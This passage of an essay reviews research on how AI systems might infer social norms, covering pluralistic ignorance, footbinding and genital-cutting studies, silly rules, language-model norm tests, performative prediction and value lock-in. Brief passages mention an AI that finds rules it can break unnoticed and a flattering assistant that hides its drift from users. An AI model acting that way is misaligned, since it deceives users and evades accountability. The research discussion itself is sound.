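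Some of this error is nearly unavoidable. When almost everyone agrees with a statement, guesses have much more room to be too low than too high, so even random mistakes pull the average guess down. The survey's other question, on whether governments and companies should give women priority when hiring leaders, leaves more room for error in both directions. Respondents underestimated support for this in most countries but overestimated it in 20, including by 20 points in Poland. They generally gave too much weight to the minority view and exaggerated the differences between men and women. An AI therefore can't correct for pluralistic ignorance by assuming that every norm is less popular than it looks.

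The answer also depends on the norm. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh. As in the earlier experiment, the students underestimated how many others thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. But only 14% of the men and 23% of the women rejected the statement that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and only 24% of the men and 35% of the women rejected the statement that a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works. On these questions, most students who misjudged their peers underestimated how conservative those peers were.

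Showing students the true level of support for women working did not change their own expectations of working. It also made male students think that more of their peers worried about the children of working mothers. Alkhuzam and colleagues suggest that this belief may have suited men who didn't want more competition for jobs. In *Information and Social Norms*, however, Aloud, Al-Rashood and colleagues (2020) found that female students underestimated how many of their peers expected to work, and that learning the truth raised their own expectations. The results may differ because these women learned what others like them planned to do, rather than what others would permit.

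Low female employment in Saudi Arabia may therefore reflect both a rule that few people support and another that most people sincerely endorse. An AI that discovered the hidden support for women working might conclude that only a misunderstanding kept women from taking jobs, which would be wrong for many families with small children.

### Enforcing a rule one dislikes

Looking at who enforces a rule may not reveal who believes in it, even though scolding a neighbour seems to take more conviction than obeying. In the village with the painted doors, people enforced the rule because the others would snub them if they didn't. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) propose in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people who have given in to pressure also criticise others to make themselves look sincere.

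Willer and colleagues ran two experiments, one with a wine tasting and one in which participants judged an academic text. They report that in both, participants who had conformed because of social pressure went on to publicly criticise a lone person who had not. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) had earlier compared such behaviour to Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, in which citizens who are afraid of seeming stupid praise a robe that doesn't exist.

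Pretenders who enforce a norm apparently do convince others. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, summarise the argument of Willer and colleagues that audiences consider enforcers more sincere than people who don't enforce, although the enforcers are more likely to have broken the norm in private. An AI could make the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of sincere believers scold a rule-breaker and 30% of pretenders do. A pretender is then 1.5 times as likely to scold as a believer, so seeing someone scold should make the AI slightly less confident that the person believes in the rule. The experiments involved opinions about wine, which matter less to most people than religion or family honour, but they are enough to show that enforcing a norm isn't reliable evidence of believing in it.

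A norm can even survive when people know that it is unpopular. Colombians say "no sea sapo" ("don't be a toad") to tell someone to mind their own business and not inform on others. Fergusson, Guerra and Robinson studied this with university students in *Anti-Social Norms* (2024). One student divided some money with another, and a third could punish an unfair division. In one version, a student who faced punishment could reply with the toad message, which cost nobody anything. The possibility of this reply discouraged punishment so much that the divisions were as unfair as if no one could punish.

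About 80% of the players thought it was inappropriate to send the message, and players correctly predicted that most others agreed. Yet at first 55% of the students receiving messages expected senders to use it, and nearly a third of the senders who were punished eventually did. Telling players what others approve of would achieve little here, because they already knew. Being able to send the message reduced fairness most among students whose grandparents or great-grandparents had lived through La Violencia, a civil war in which keeping information from the enemy was very important. The norm may have persisted after the danger that made it useful had passed.

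### Footbinding and genital cutting

An observer can also go wrong by assuming that people who follow a harmful norm would abandon it if they could. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of people who practise female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. The practice has no documented health benefits and can cause severe pain, infection, infertility and sometimes fatal complications in childbirth.

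Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explained Chinese footbinding and infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, as marriage conventions. In his account, parents follow the custom because they want their daughters to marry, and no family can safely stop alone. UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10* quotes Mackie as saying that parents cut their daughters because they love them, and will stop for the same reason.

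The end of footbinding fits this explanation well. The custom had lasted about 1,000 years, but a passage reproduced in Big Think's *How to Change Society* reports that in one rural area south of Beijing, 99% of women born before 1890 had bound feet and none born after 1919 did. Private reasons would be unlikely to vanish from nearly every family within 30 years, although China was changing in many other ways at the time. Mackie largely credits associations of parents who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, and he recommended the same method against female genital cutting. In 1998, he learned that villages in Senegal had devised such pledges without knowing about the theory.

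Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, tested a prediction of this theory. In their model, as in the gift-giving game, families do well only if they match. A successful marriage is worth b to a family, cutting a daughter costs c, and families marry only into families with the same practice. If a share p of families cut, the average scores are:

Cutting: pb − c

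Not cutting: (1 − p)b

Cutting and not cutting earn a family the same number of points when p, the share of families that cut, equals (b + c) ÷ 2b. With b = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 60%. If 70% of families cut, a family gets 5 points by cutting and 3 by not cutting, so the practice spreads until everyone follows it. If 50% cut, the scores are reversed and the practice dies out. A community should therefore end up with nearly all families cutting or nearly none.

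Parents may not tell officials the truth about cutting, so the researchers looked for other evidence in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there usually have their daughters cut by the summer before the girls start school, and young girls have henna on their feet only when they are cut. In 2013, photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly all the girls starting at 45 schools, each in a different community. Doctors also asked the girls about cutting during a routine medical exam. The researchers collected data on about 2,300 girls.

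In one of the 45 communities, every girl in the data had been cut. Rates in the other 44 were spread smoothly, with no gap between low-rate and high-rate communities. Families who cut their daughters often lived next door to families who did not.

A community might contain two groups that marry only among themselves, one that cuts its girls and one that doesn't. Efferson and colleagues extended the model to allow for this and found that such a mixture still wouldn't last. They also gave 2,260 adults a test that measures how readily people associate pictures of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. If there had been two groups with opposite norms, the scores should have formed two clusters, but they formed only one. Communities with more cutting also tended to have more favourable associations with it, so what people did there was some guide to how they felt.

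Efferson and colleagues suggest that families may cut girls because they think their religion requires it or because they think it makes them feminine. Powerful men may also demand it as a sign of fidelity. If so, persuading families to stop together may not be enough. In a University of Zurich announcement of the study, Vogt warns that public declarations may attract only families already inclined to stop, and have little effect on those with private reasons for cutting.

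These findings are strong evidence against the simple version of the marriage theory, in which all families have the same things to gain and lose. But as Efferson and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that marriage prospects are unimportant. In every community, some families said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's cutting practices. If families also differ in how much they value cutting for its own sake, the most committed might cut whatever their neighbours did, while others mainly did the same as their neighbours. Young and colleagues, in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, include both social penalties and private preferences in their model. They apply it to Somalia, where families are moving from an extremely invasive form of cutting to a milder one, and ask whether the milder form will be a step towards ending the practice or become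 a lasting norm.

Even perfect evidence that parents sincerely want their daughter to undergo genital cutting would not give an AI a reason to help them. It would show what the parents want, not what the girl wants, and she is usually six or younger. The mother's approval may also be an adaptive preference, one she formed because she grew up with no alternative.

### Reading the pattern of variation

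The study in Gezira shows that an observer can learn more from the distribution of a behaviour than from its average alone. Suppose half the families in a northern region and half in a southern region follow some custom. An AI that had only these averages would see no difference between the regions. But in the north, everyone follows the custom in half the villages and nobody does in the rest, while in the south, every village is evenly split. The northern pattern suggests that people are matching their neighbours, and the southern one suggests that families are acting on their own reasons.

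Under Bayes' rule, such evidence can build up quickly. Suppose 90% of villages would be close to 0% or 100% if people were following a convention, but only 15% would be if people were following their own wishes. A village in between is then 8.5 times as likely if people are following their own wishes. Three such villages would multiply the odds in favor of that explanation by about 600, if the villages were independent of one another and the AI had considered the right explanations.

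When nearly everyone behaves the same way, it is harder to tell whether they endorse the norm. Nearly everyone in a town may brush their teeth, but that doesn't mean they would rather stop. Very few Saudi wives worked outside the home, which could have reflected a real consensus, a mistaken belief about what the neighbours thought, or a shared worry about children. It took a survey to tell these explanations apart.

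Suppose an office passes around an envelope to collect money for colleagues' birthdays. An AI trying to work out whether employees endorse the custom would learn more from a list of who gave than from the total. If a third of the employees regularly gave nothing and their colleagues treated them no worse, fear of disapproval would be a poor explanation for why the others gave. If everyone always gave, the AI couldn't tell from the list whether they endorsed the custom or feared disapproval.

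### Robots that learn norms by watching or asking

Many robotics researchers want social robots, which interact with people, to learn local norms. Coggins and Steinert argue that pluralistic ignorance will mislead these robots whether they learn by observation or by survey. They imagine a company that asks a community which norms its robot should follow. Eighty per cent endorse a particular norm, but many of them privately dislike it and endorse it only because they think everyone else supports it, so the robot follows a norm that many people don't want.

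The Saudi evidence supports the argument about observation. A robot that learned only from what households did would have seen almost no wives working outside the home, and could not have discovered that most husbands thought wives should be allowed to.

Their argument about surveys is weaker. The same husbands answered very differently when researchers asked for their own opinions anonymously, and the list method suggests they were telling the truth. A company that asked them what their neighbours thought would have got a much lower figure. So a survey can reveal an unwanted norm if it asks about people's own views and they trust that their answers are private. People may find that harder to trust when a robot with a camera is asking the questions in their living room.

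Coggins and Steinert recommend focus groups and discussions in which developers ask people whether they endorse a norm or follow it because others expect them to. That is the right question, but asking it in a group is risky because, if Willer and colleagues are right, people who feel pressure to conform may criticise anyone who speaks against the norm. It would be safer to collect anonymous answers first and then let the group discuss the results. Discussion does seem to help people understand one another, since Saudi men who often talked with friends and relatives about women's work had much more accurate beliefs about what others thought. But those men may have talked more because they already knew it was safe.

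Developers need to ask what people expect others to do as well as what they approve of. A robot that knew only that Colombian students disapproved of the toad message would fail to predict that they use it. Developers who assumed that people secretly oppose every harmful norm would have misjudged many parents in Gezira and the Saudi students who thought that children suffer when their mothers work.

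A robot can't learn from a survey, even an accurate one, whether it should do what the majority wants. Coggins and Steinert point out that white Americans generally endorsed racial segregation for much of the country's history, so a robot that followed their views would have helped enforce it. The husbands in Riyadh were giving their opinions about what women should be allowed to do. If a woman asks an AI to help her find a job, the case for helping her is the same whether 87% of the husbands approve or 13%.

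## Can an AI tell an enforced norm from a habit?

A survey can show what people privately think of a norm, but an AI that joins a community often has to act before it can ask anyone. It has to infer from people's behaviour which practices they would punish it for skipping. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with an AI that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil.

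Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and keep the finished ones warm. The smoke may make the shaft harder and straighter, but it does nothing obvious for the feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with shotguns. An AI that cared only about hitting animals would drop much of this work. It would then resemble the one man in the village who makes his arrows differently. His have bright feathers and are 2.3 metres long, while nobody else's are longer than 1.7 metres. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

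Some rules protect people directly, as a speed limit does. Others, like the one about feathers, have no material effect on anyone, but people still punish whoever breaks them. There are also shared patterns that nobody enforces. For example, most of the men might happen to face the river while they work, but not mind if a visitor faced the other way. Such patterns can spread widely. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes female fruit flies that copy one another's choice of mates until the preference becomes a local tradition.

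| | Breaking it directly harms someone else | People punish whoever breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that protects welfare | Yes | Yes |
| Arbitrary rule | No | Yes |
| Habit | No | No |

As long as everyone conforms, an observer sees no punishment and often can't tell the three apart.

### What pointless rules are good for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if obeying it directly benefits someone else, and silly if it doesn't. They stress that silly rules may mean a great deal to the people who follow them. They argue that such rules help members of a group find out whether their neighbours still punish rule-breakers.

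Suppose a trader wants to know whether bystanders at a market would step in against a thief. If the trader waits for a theft to find out, someone may lose their goods. But if the market also has a rule that everyone takes off their hat at the gate, the trader can watch what bystanders do when somebody keeps a hat on.

The researchers simulated groups of 100 members. Each encounter involved two members, one as the possible victim and the other as the bystander, and a rule picked at random. An outsider then broke the rule unless the bystander was a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gained 1 point if the outsider complied and lost 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim's score didn't change either way. Punishers gave up a small part of their score to show that they were punishers, and any member could leave the group for good. If 60% of members were punishers, a victim under an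 important rule gained 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, so the group was worth staying in. If fewer than 50% were punishers, the victim lost points on average, so the group wasn't worth staying in.

Members didn't know how many punishers there were and had to estimate it from the bystanders they met. For a member who was very unsure, the estimate was:

(1.2 + punishers seen) ÷ (2 + bystanders seen)

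The member's estimate of the share of bystanders who punish starts at 60%. After one important encounter with a bystander who does nothing, it falls to 1.2 ÷ 3 = 40%, and the member may abandon a good group. Silly rules add encounters without replacing the important ones. With nine silly encounters for each important one, the member sees ten bystanders instead of one while taking the same risk. If six of the ten punish, the estimate stays at 7.2 ÷ 12 = 60%.

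In the simulations, silly rules helped groups only under some conditions. When members were confident that 60% were punishers, more silly rules made a group more likely to shrink or collapse. With nine silly encounters for each important one, a loss of 0.02 per encounter adds up to 0.2, which cancels a victim's average gain. But when members were unsure how many punishers there were and punishing reduced their payoff only slightly, about 75% of groups with nine silly rules in ten survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilizing. When the researchers cut the share of punishers to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

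This assumes that anyone who punishes one kind of violation punishes every kind. In an office where people frown at the wrong shoes but ignore bullying, a newcomer who saw the reaction to shoes would wrongly expect people to object to bullying too.

### The harmless berry

In the simulations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, members already knew the rules and punishers punished automatically. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had programs learn by trial and error both to follow rules and to punish. Eight programs at a time moved around a small grid and earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One colour of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when every berry became worth 1 point to the poisoned program. The delay made it very hard to learn which colour was poisonous.

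The programs could also fire a beam at one another. The shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and a program that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour. A program that hit a marked one received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Other populations also had a taboo on a harmless berry, with the same mark and the same reward for punishing.

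Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poisonous berries. A taboo on those berries helped, and adding a silly taboo on harmless berries helped more. Programs with both taboos got more practice at punishing early on, and later ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden. They were also less likely to go back to shooting programs that had broken no taboo. But the extra taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of learning, because punishing a program for eating a harmless berry wastes points.

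The researchers supplied the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers, so the experiment doesn't show how silly rules arise. The programs also didn't have to work out what counts as an offence, which is a newcomer's hardest task.

### Rules that are worth obeying anyway

A rule can be worth obeying even if it isn't evidence that anyone prefers what it requires. The researchers could have chosen any harmless berry as the second taboo. The programs had good reason to avoid the chosen berry, but their avoidance wasn't evidence of how it tasted. Similarly, an AI among the Awá would be right to use dark feathers and could infer that people will object to bright ones, but it shouldn't conclude that dark feathers fly better or that the men find them prettier.

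People sometimes care about the content of a silly rule. The Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and the feathers belong in the headbands and bracelets that women make for men's religious rituals. The rule may well express something the Awá would stand by on reflection. The mockery alone doesn't show this, because people also mock others for breaking rules whose content they don't care about.

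Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes an AI would make if it treated all enforced rules alike. First, it would expect them to vary equally from place to place, although important rules usually differ for a reason and silly ones may differ for none. After a year in one country, it would be too confident that the next had the same dress code, and not confident enough that it had a speed limit. Second, it would give the rules equal weight when it couldn't follow them all. In a burning building, an AI should put keeping exits clear ahead of the dress code.

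Ignoring silly rules may be unsafe for an AI even when there is no emergency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of self-driving cars ignored the minor customs of the road. Human drivers might then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforced the rules, including the important ones.

### Acting on precedent

The simulated members and the berry-eating programs were all trying to score points. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains norms without assuming that people pursue a score. It models a person as something like a large language model, which continues a text in the way its training makes likely. In effect, a person asks "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and acts on the answer.

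They define a convention, more broadly than Lewis did, as a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If people remembered others acting differently, they would act differently too. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval, including a remark to a friend about a prime minister who will never hear it. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, and that convention must hold among a large group of people who are mostly strangers. By this definition, a family's way of celebrating birthdays is a convention but not a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise treats families and friends separately, because one person can do a lot to change what is appropriate among them.

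Leibo and colleagues also separate explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones. Most people know when a stranger is standing too close, but few could state the rule. An AI that asked a community to list its norms would miss many implicit ones and have to learn them from examples.

If the theory is right, it weakens status-quo inference. IRL and RLSP assume that Alice acts as she does because she is pursuing a reward, but she may only be continuing a pattern. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, and claim that their theory explains the same facts more simply than reward-based theories do. If both kinds of theory fit the same facts, watching Alice can't settle which is true. An Alice who only continues a pattern would be a realistic version of the Alice in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof who wants nothing and just follows her policy. The theory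 allows for tastes but treats them as products of experience and culture, so Alice's tastes could result from the customs they seem to explain.

### Normative competence

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms, and expect them to do so by observing sanctions. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) want to build AI systems that can do this. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call this ability normative competence, which means working out which norms a community enforces and following them. An AI needs to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust its own behaviour. Attribution is the step that separates norms from habits. For example, if customers stop replying to an AI sales agent, it has to work out whether they objected to the price, the jokes or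 the time of its messages.

Their formal standard compares an AI with one that knew the community's rules from the start. The AI is competent if it does nearly as well across many possible communities. It can only come so close, because it can discover some rules only by breaking them and being punished.

Hadfield and colleagues distinguish competence from normative compliance, which means keeping to the rules even when nobody is likely to punish a violation. A competent AI that wasn't compliant would be good at finding the rules it could break unnoticed. They also doubt that observation will be enough. Suppose an AI chooses suppliers for a shop, and a local politician urges it to drop one who opposed the politician's re-election. Records of past sanctions may not cover the case. They propose new institutions that an AI could consult while working, in which citizens' assemblies or juries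 would decide what is acceptable.

The programme is for democracies, where people can change the rules they enforce. But competence works equally well anywhere, including in a segregated town.

### A newcomer shut out of the debate

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested normative competence in language models in *Reading the Room*. Two copies of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with a newcomer, Google's even smaller Gemma 3 4B. The GPT-5 nano copies followed a norm that nobody had explained to the newcomer. If the newcomer's last message complied with the norm, they shared their reasoning, which improved its answers. Otherwise, they replied only "No response."

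The researchers invented 48 norms so that no model could know them from its training. Some required a check mark, fewer than 30 words or the word "true" exactly twice. Others used made-up words, such as "velmish" in place of "a". Each test ran for 50 questions with several rounds of discussion. The newcomer mostly watched at first and mostly took part later.

The newcomer's accuracy stayed below 30% when it was given a record of its last ten debates. Even a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, rarely followed the norm under these conditions. The test was somewhat unfair, because the prompt didn't mention that the group might have norms. It only encouraged the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. A person who met with silence in a new group would probably suspect an unwritten rule.

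Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model edits the newcomer's message to fit the group. The simplest version, which showed the model past conversations and told it to match their patterns, did best overall. Other versions first had the model write down a guess at the rule, compare accepted messages with rejected ones, or reason about what each regular believed. Messages followed the norm 69% of the time when Gemma 4 31B ran the modules, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano.

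Some of the failures had little to do with understanding the group. Models followed a norm 61% of the time when it required one small insertion, but only 17% of the time when it set an exact count, probably because they are bad at keeping count while they write. Other failures are harder to explain. With the simplest module, Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but began them with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was the norm.

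### Copying the habits too

The researchers next gave the regulars personal habits that had no effect on who could join the discussion. The better a system followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied. In one test, the norm was only to include a lightning bolt, but the module's written guess was that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". Modules that took rejected messages into account still copied the habits, though somewhat less.

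A newcomer could find out which one of these four was the norm by sending two messages. The first would contain only the bolt and the star. If the regulars answered, the norm would be one of those two, and a second message with only the bolt would show which. But the newcomer had little reason to try this, because a message with all four would also get an answer.

Wynn and colleagues therefore made it hard to copy everything. They told the newcomer and its module that messages could not exceed 200 words, and gave the regulars long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. A system that understood which behaviour mattered would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly all the systems. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three, both fell by more than half. Poor judgement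 about what to copy need not explain the whole drop, because the extra text may also have made the norm harder to spot.

Children also copy pointless actions, as the puzzle-box experiments showed, but they are more selective. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that children often copy such actions because they take them to be norms. They also cite a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues, in which preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying meant a material loss. The children and the models did different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the children's selectivity is a skill the models lacked.

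None of the modules ran on the strongest models available in late 2026. The large gap between Gemma 4 31B and the two weaker models suggests that more capable ones would follow more norms. It is less clear that they would also copy fewer habits, since in these tests norm-following and habit-copying rose together.

### From what is common to what is good

The module that wrote "must" about the star had inferred a requirement from what the regulars did. An AI might also infer that what people commonly do is good. People make a similar inference, with some reason. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* reports that the behaviours adults speak of with approval are also more common, and suggests that people respond warmly to such behaviour partly because it is familiar. An AI that learned from human writing could pick up the same association.

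The best-known experiment on language models tests whether ideals influence a model's answers, rather than whether the model can infer norms from behavior. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and ideal amounts of various things, and for the first number that came to mind. For hours of television a day, the answers were 3.36, 1.85 and 3.25. In 24 of 36 categories, the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average, a pattern earlier research had found in people. The researchers conclude that the model's answers are partly descriptive and partly prescriptive.

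Those 36 categories are weak evidence, because in most of them GPT-4 gave an answer close to 3, even where that made no sense. For example, its spontaneous figure for calories in a day was 3.7. The ideal was usually below the average, and often zero, so a small number tended to fall on the ideal side of the average. A program that always answered 3 would have landed on that side in 26 of the 36 categories, two more than GPT-4.

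In a more convincing experiment, they invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, about 45 on average. Some prompts described glubbing as healthy and gave higher grades to people who did more of it, while others did the reverse. The model reported the average accurately either way, but the number it gave spontaneously shifted towards the amount the prompt presented as better. An AI with this bias might overestimate how well people normally behave, and so overlook the gap between what they do and what they think they should do.

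Researchers could test whether a model treats what is common as good by reversing the glubbing experiment. They would keep the health effects the same, change how many hours most people glub, and ask the model for the ideal number. If the ideal rose with the average, the model would be treating what most people do as a recommendation. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so researchers would need to run both versions of the experiment on current models.

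Even a model that distinguished what is common from what is good could be wrong about what is common now. Coggins and Steinert consider robots that learn norms from text such as children's stories, and warn that stories only ten or twenty years old may contain ideas about parenting that people have since dropped. They argue this from how such training works and did not test it on language models. The risk is greatest for norms that have changed recently, because most of the writing about them predates the change.

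## Does acting on the inference entrench what exists?

An AI that learned about parenting from twenty-year-old stories would at first give dated advice. If millions of parents followed it, some would go back to the older ways, and the AI's beliefs about how parents behave would become more accurate even though it had learned nothing new.

An AI entrenches an existing arrangement when it makes that arrangement harder to change. It can do this by protecting the arrangement because it believes people want it, and RLSP's tendency to favour inaction would encourage this. It can also help produce the next state of the world and then treat that state as new evidence of what people want.

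### Protecting a norm that is about to end

On the street where families give each other expensive presents, a family gains by switching to small ones only if more than 60% of the others have switched. Suppose 70% have decided to switch this December. They all use a shopping assistant that remembers what they bought last year and suggests something similar, and one in six of them accepts the suggestion. Only about 58% of families then give small presents. Because this is below 60%, they do slightly worse than the families giving expensive ones, and the old norm recovers.

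Most families ignored the assistant, but its suggestions still preserved a norm that all of them disliked. If 90% of families had decided to switch, the same suggestions would have left 75% giving small presents, and the norm would have ended anyway. A weak influence on individuals matters most when a group is close to its tipping point.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a canteen sells fish and lentils. Half of its customers take whichever dish is in front. The other half choose the dish they prefer, and 60% of them prefer lentils. In the first week, a cook happens to put the fish in front. After that, an AI predicts each week's sales from the previous week's and puts the dish it expects to sell better in front.

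Fish's share of sales with fish in front = 50% + (40% of 50%) = 70%

Fish's share of sales with lentils in front = 40% of 50% = 20%

The AI sees that fish made up 70% of sales, predicts 70% for the next week and leaves the fish in front. The prediction comes true every week. If the cook had started with the lentils in front, the AI would have predicted 20% for fish and been right too. A manager who trusted the figures might drop the lentils, although more customers actively want them than want fish.

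Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is about. A 2026 survey, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describes the resulting cycle: a model's predictions change people's surroundings, and the changed surroundings supply the data for the next version of the model. Write D(θ) for the data that people produce while a model with settings θ is in use. The model is performatively stable if

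θ is the best fit to D(θ)

Retraining a stable model on data it helped produce leaves it unchanged. The canteen has two stable predictions, 70% and 20%, and the cook's accident determined which one the AI reached.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, repeated retraining leads to a stable model that is also nearly the most accurate one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining settles on the model that performs worst once the effects of its predictions are counted. Even a perfectly accurate model may have learned little about what people want. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning (finding patterns in what people do) from steering (changing what they do). The canteen AI does both, since swapping the two dishes would change what half of the customers eat.

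### Values that lag behind a changing world

At Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's model of those values, and E for the values that would suit the user's current environment. For example, V might be how much someone cares about privacy, while new technology keeps changing how much it makes sense to care. Leaving out other people's influence, the user and the assistant change as follows:

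Change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Change in M = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its record of their past values with strength α and updates that record at rate λ. The user learns from the environment at rate w. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures how much the assistant influences the user.

If the environment keeps moving at speed v, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance:

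1. In the long run V, M and E all move at speed v. The assistant closes a share λ of its gap with the user at each step, so it can move at speed v only if it trails the user by v/λ.
2. It therefore pulls the user back by α × v/λ at each step.
3. The user must learn enough to move at speed v despite this pull, so w × lag = v + αv/λ.

Lag = [(α + λ) ÷ (λw)] × v

The part in square brackets is the number of steps by which the user's values are out of date. With w = 0.05, it comes to:

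| Assistant's pull (α) | Slow assistant (λ = 0.1) | Fast assistant (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 24 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 40 steps |

People take time to learn, so their values are somewhat out of date even without an assistant. A slow assistant that strongly influences those values makes them six times as out of date, and a faster assistant removes most of the extra delay.

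Users would find it hard to notice the problem. The gap between user and assistant is v/λ however strong the pull is, and in this model people stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches them, so someone whose values are 120 steps out of date has no more reason to stop than someone whose values are 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and add that a flattering assistant would make it worse by hiding the gap.

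They also simulated sudden changes in the environment for 1,000 users and measured how long users took to regain 90% of their earlier welfare. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger, and the time rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a separate test, they made an extreme change and ran the simulation for another 120 steps. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but those with α = 0.5 were still far from the new environment at the end and relied heavily on their assistants.

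A theorem in Tomašev and colleagues' appendix shows that the gap eventually closes if the environment stops moving, although they describe the second group as trapped. Solving the two equations above for a single slow assistant and its user gives a rough idea of the delay. After 120 steps, 6% of the original gap remains with α = 0.1 and 37% with α = 0.5. With α = 0.5, reaching 6% takes about 350 steps. The model doesn't tie a step to days or years, so we can't tell from it whether that delay is serious.

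The delay can also spread to institutions, because laws and customs partly follow what people value. Tomašev and colleagues add a number κ for how strongly the environment follows people's current values. If outside forces such as new technology push the environment forward at speed v, it actually moves at:

v ÷ [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ = w and a slow assistant, the environment moves at half of v when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1 and a seventh when α is 0.5. In this "double stagnation", assistants slow change in people, people slow change in institutions, and the slower institutions give people less reason to change.

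### A cost the model assumes

In the model, E is the best set of values for the environment, and users' welfare falls the further their values are from E, so anything that slows their progress towards E must count as harm. Tomašev and colleagues prove that a stronger pull always increases the total error when the environment moves steadily, but the result depends on the assumption that people ought to follow the environment.

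Suppose a government starts persecuting a minority, and people who approve find it easier to get jobs. In the model, E has moved towards approval, and an assistant that reminds its user of their earlier commitment to equal treatment causes a harmful lag, though most people would call that lag a benefit. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, and that attachment to past values may protect people when rights are being eroded.

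Their proposed remedy has the same difficulty. The assistant would weaken its pull, and update its record faster, whenever its user's values were far from E. To do this, it would need to know which values suited the new conditions, though they accept that in practice it would have to rely on indirect signals. An assistant that treated whatever was becoming common as the right direction would favor the new status quo instead of the old one.

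The equations still support the narrower conclusion that an assistant will delay changes in its user's values, good or bad, if it learns slowly and influences the user strongly.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a feedback loop in which language models learn beliefs by training on what people write, repeat them to users, and then learn from those users. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop reduces the variety of people's beliefs and may eventually lock in false ones.

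In their mathematical version, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each has some evidence of their own, and an AI pools everyone's estimates and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes what they told the AI earlier, so they count the same evidence twice. The group never settles on the right answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

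A trust of 1 means accepting the stated precision of the other's estimate, and a trust of 0.1 means treating the estimate as a tenth as precise. With 100 people, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough to meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues point out that larger groups don't automatically meet it, because people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. Fact-checking may also break the loop.

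An AI could be estimating how many people support a norm. Suppose employees ask an office AI whether their colleagues like the birthday envelope custom. The AI answers from what employees have told it, and much of that repeats its own previous answers. From a few early compliments, everyone could become very sure that the custom is popular.

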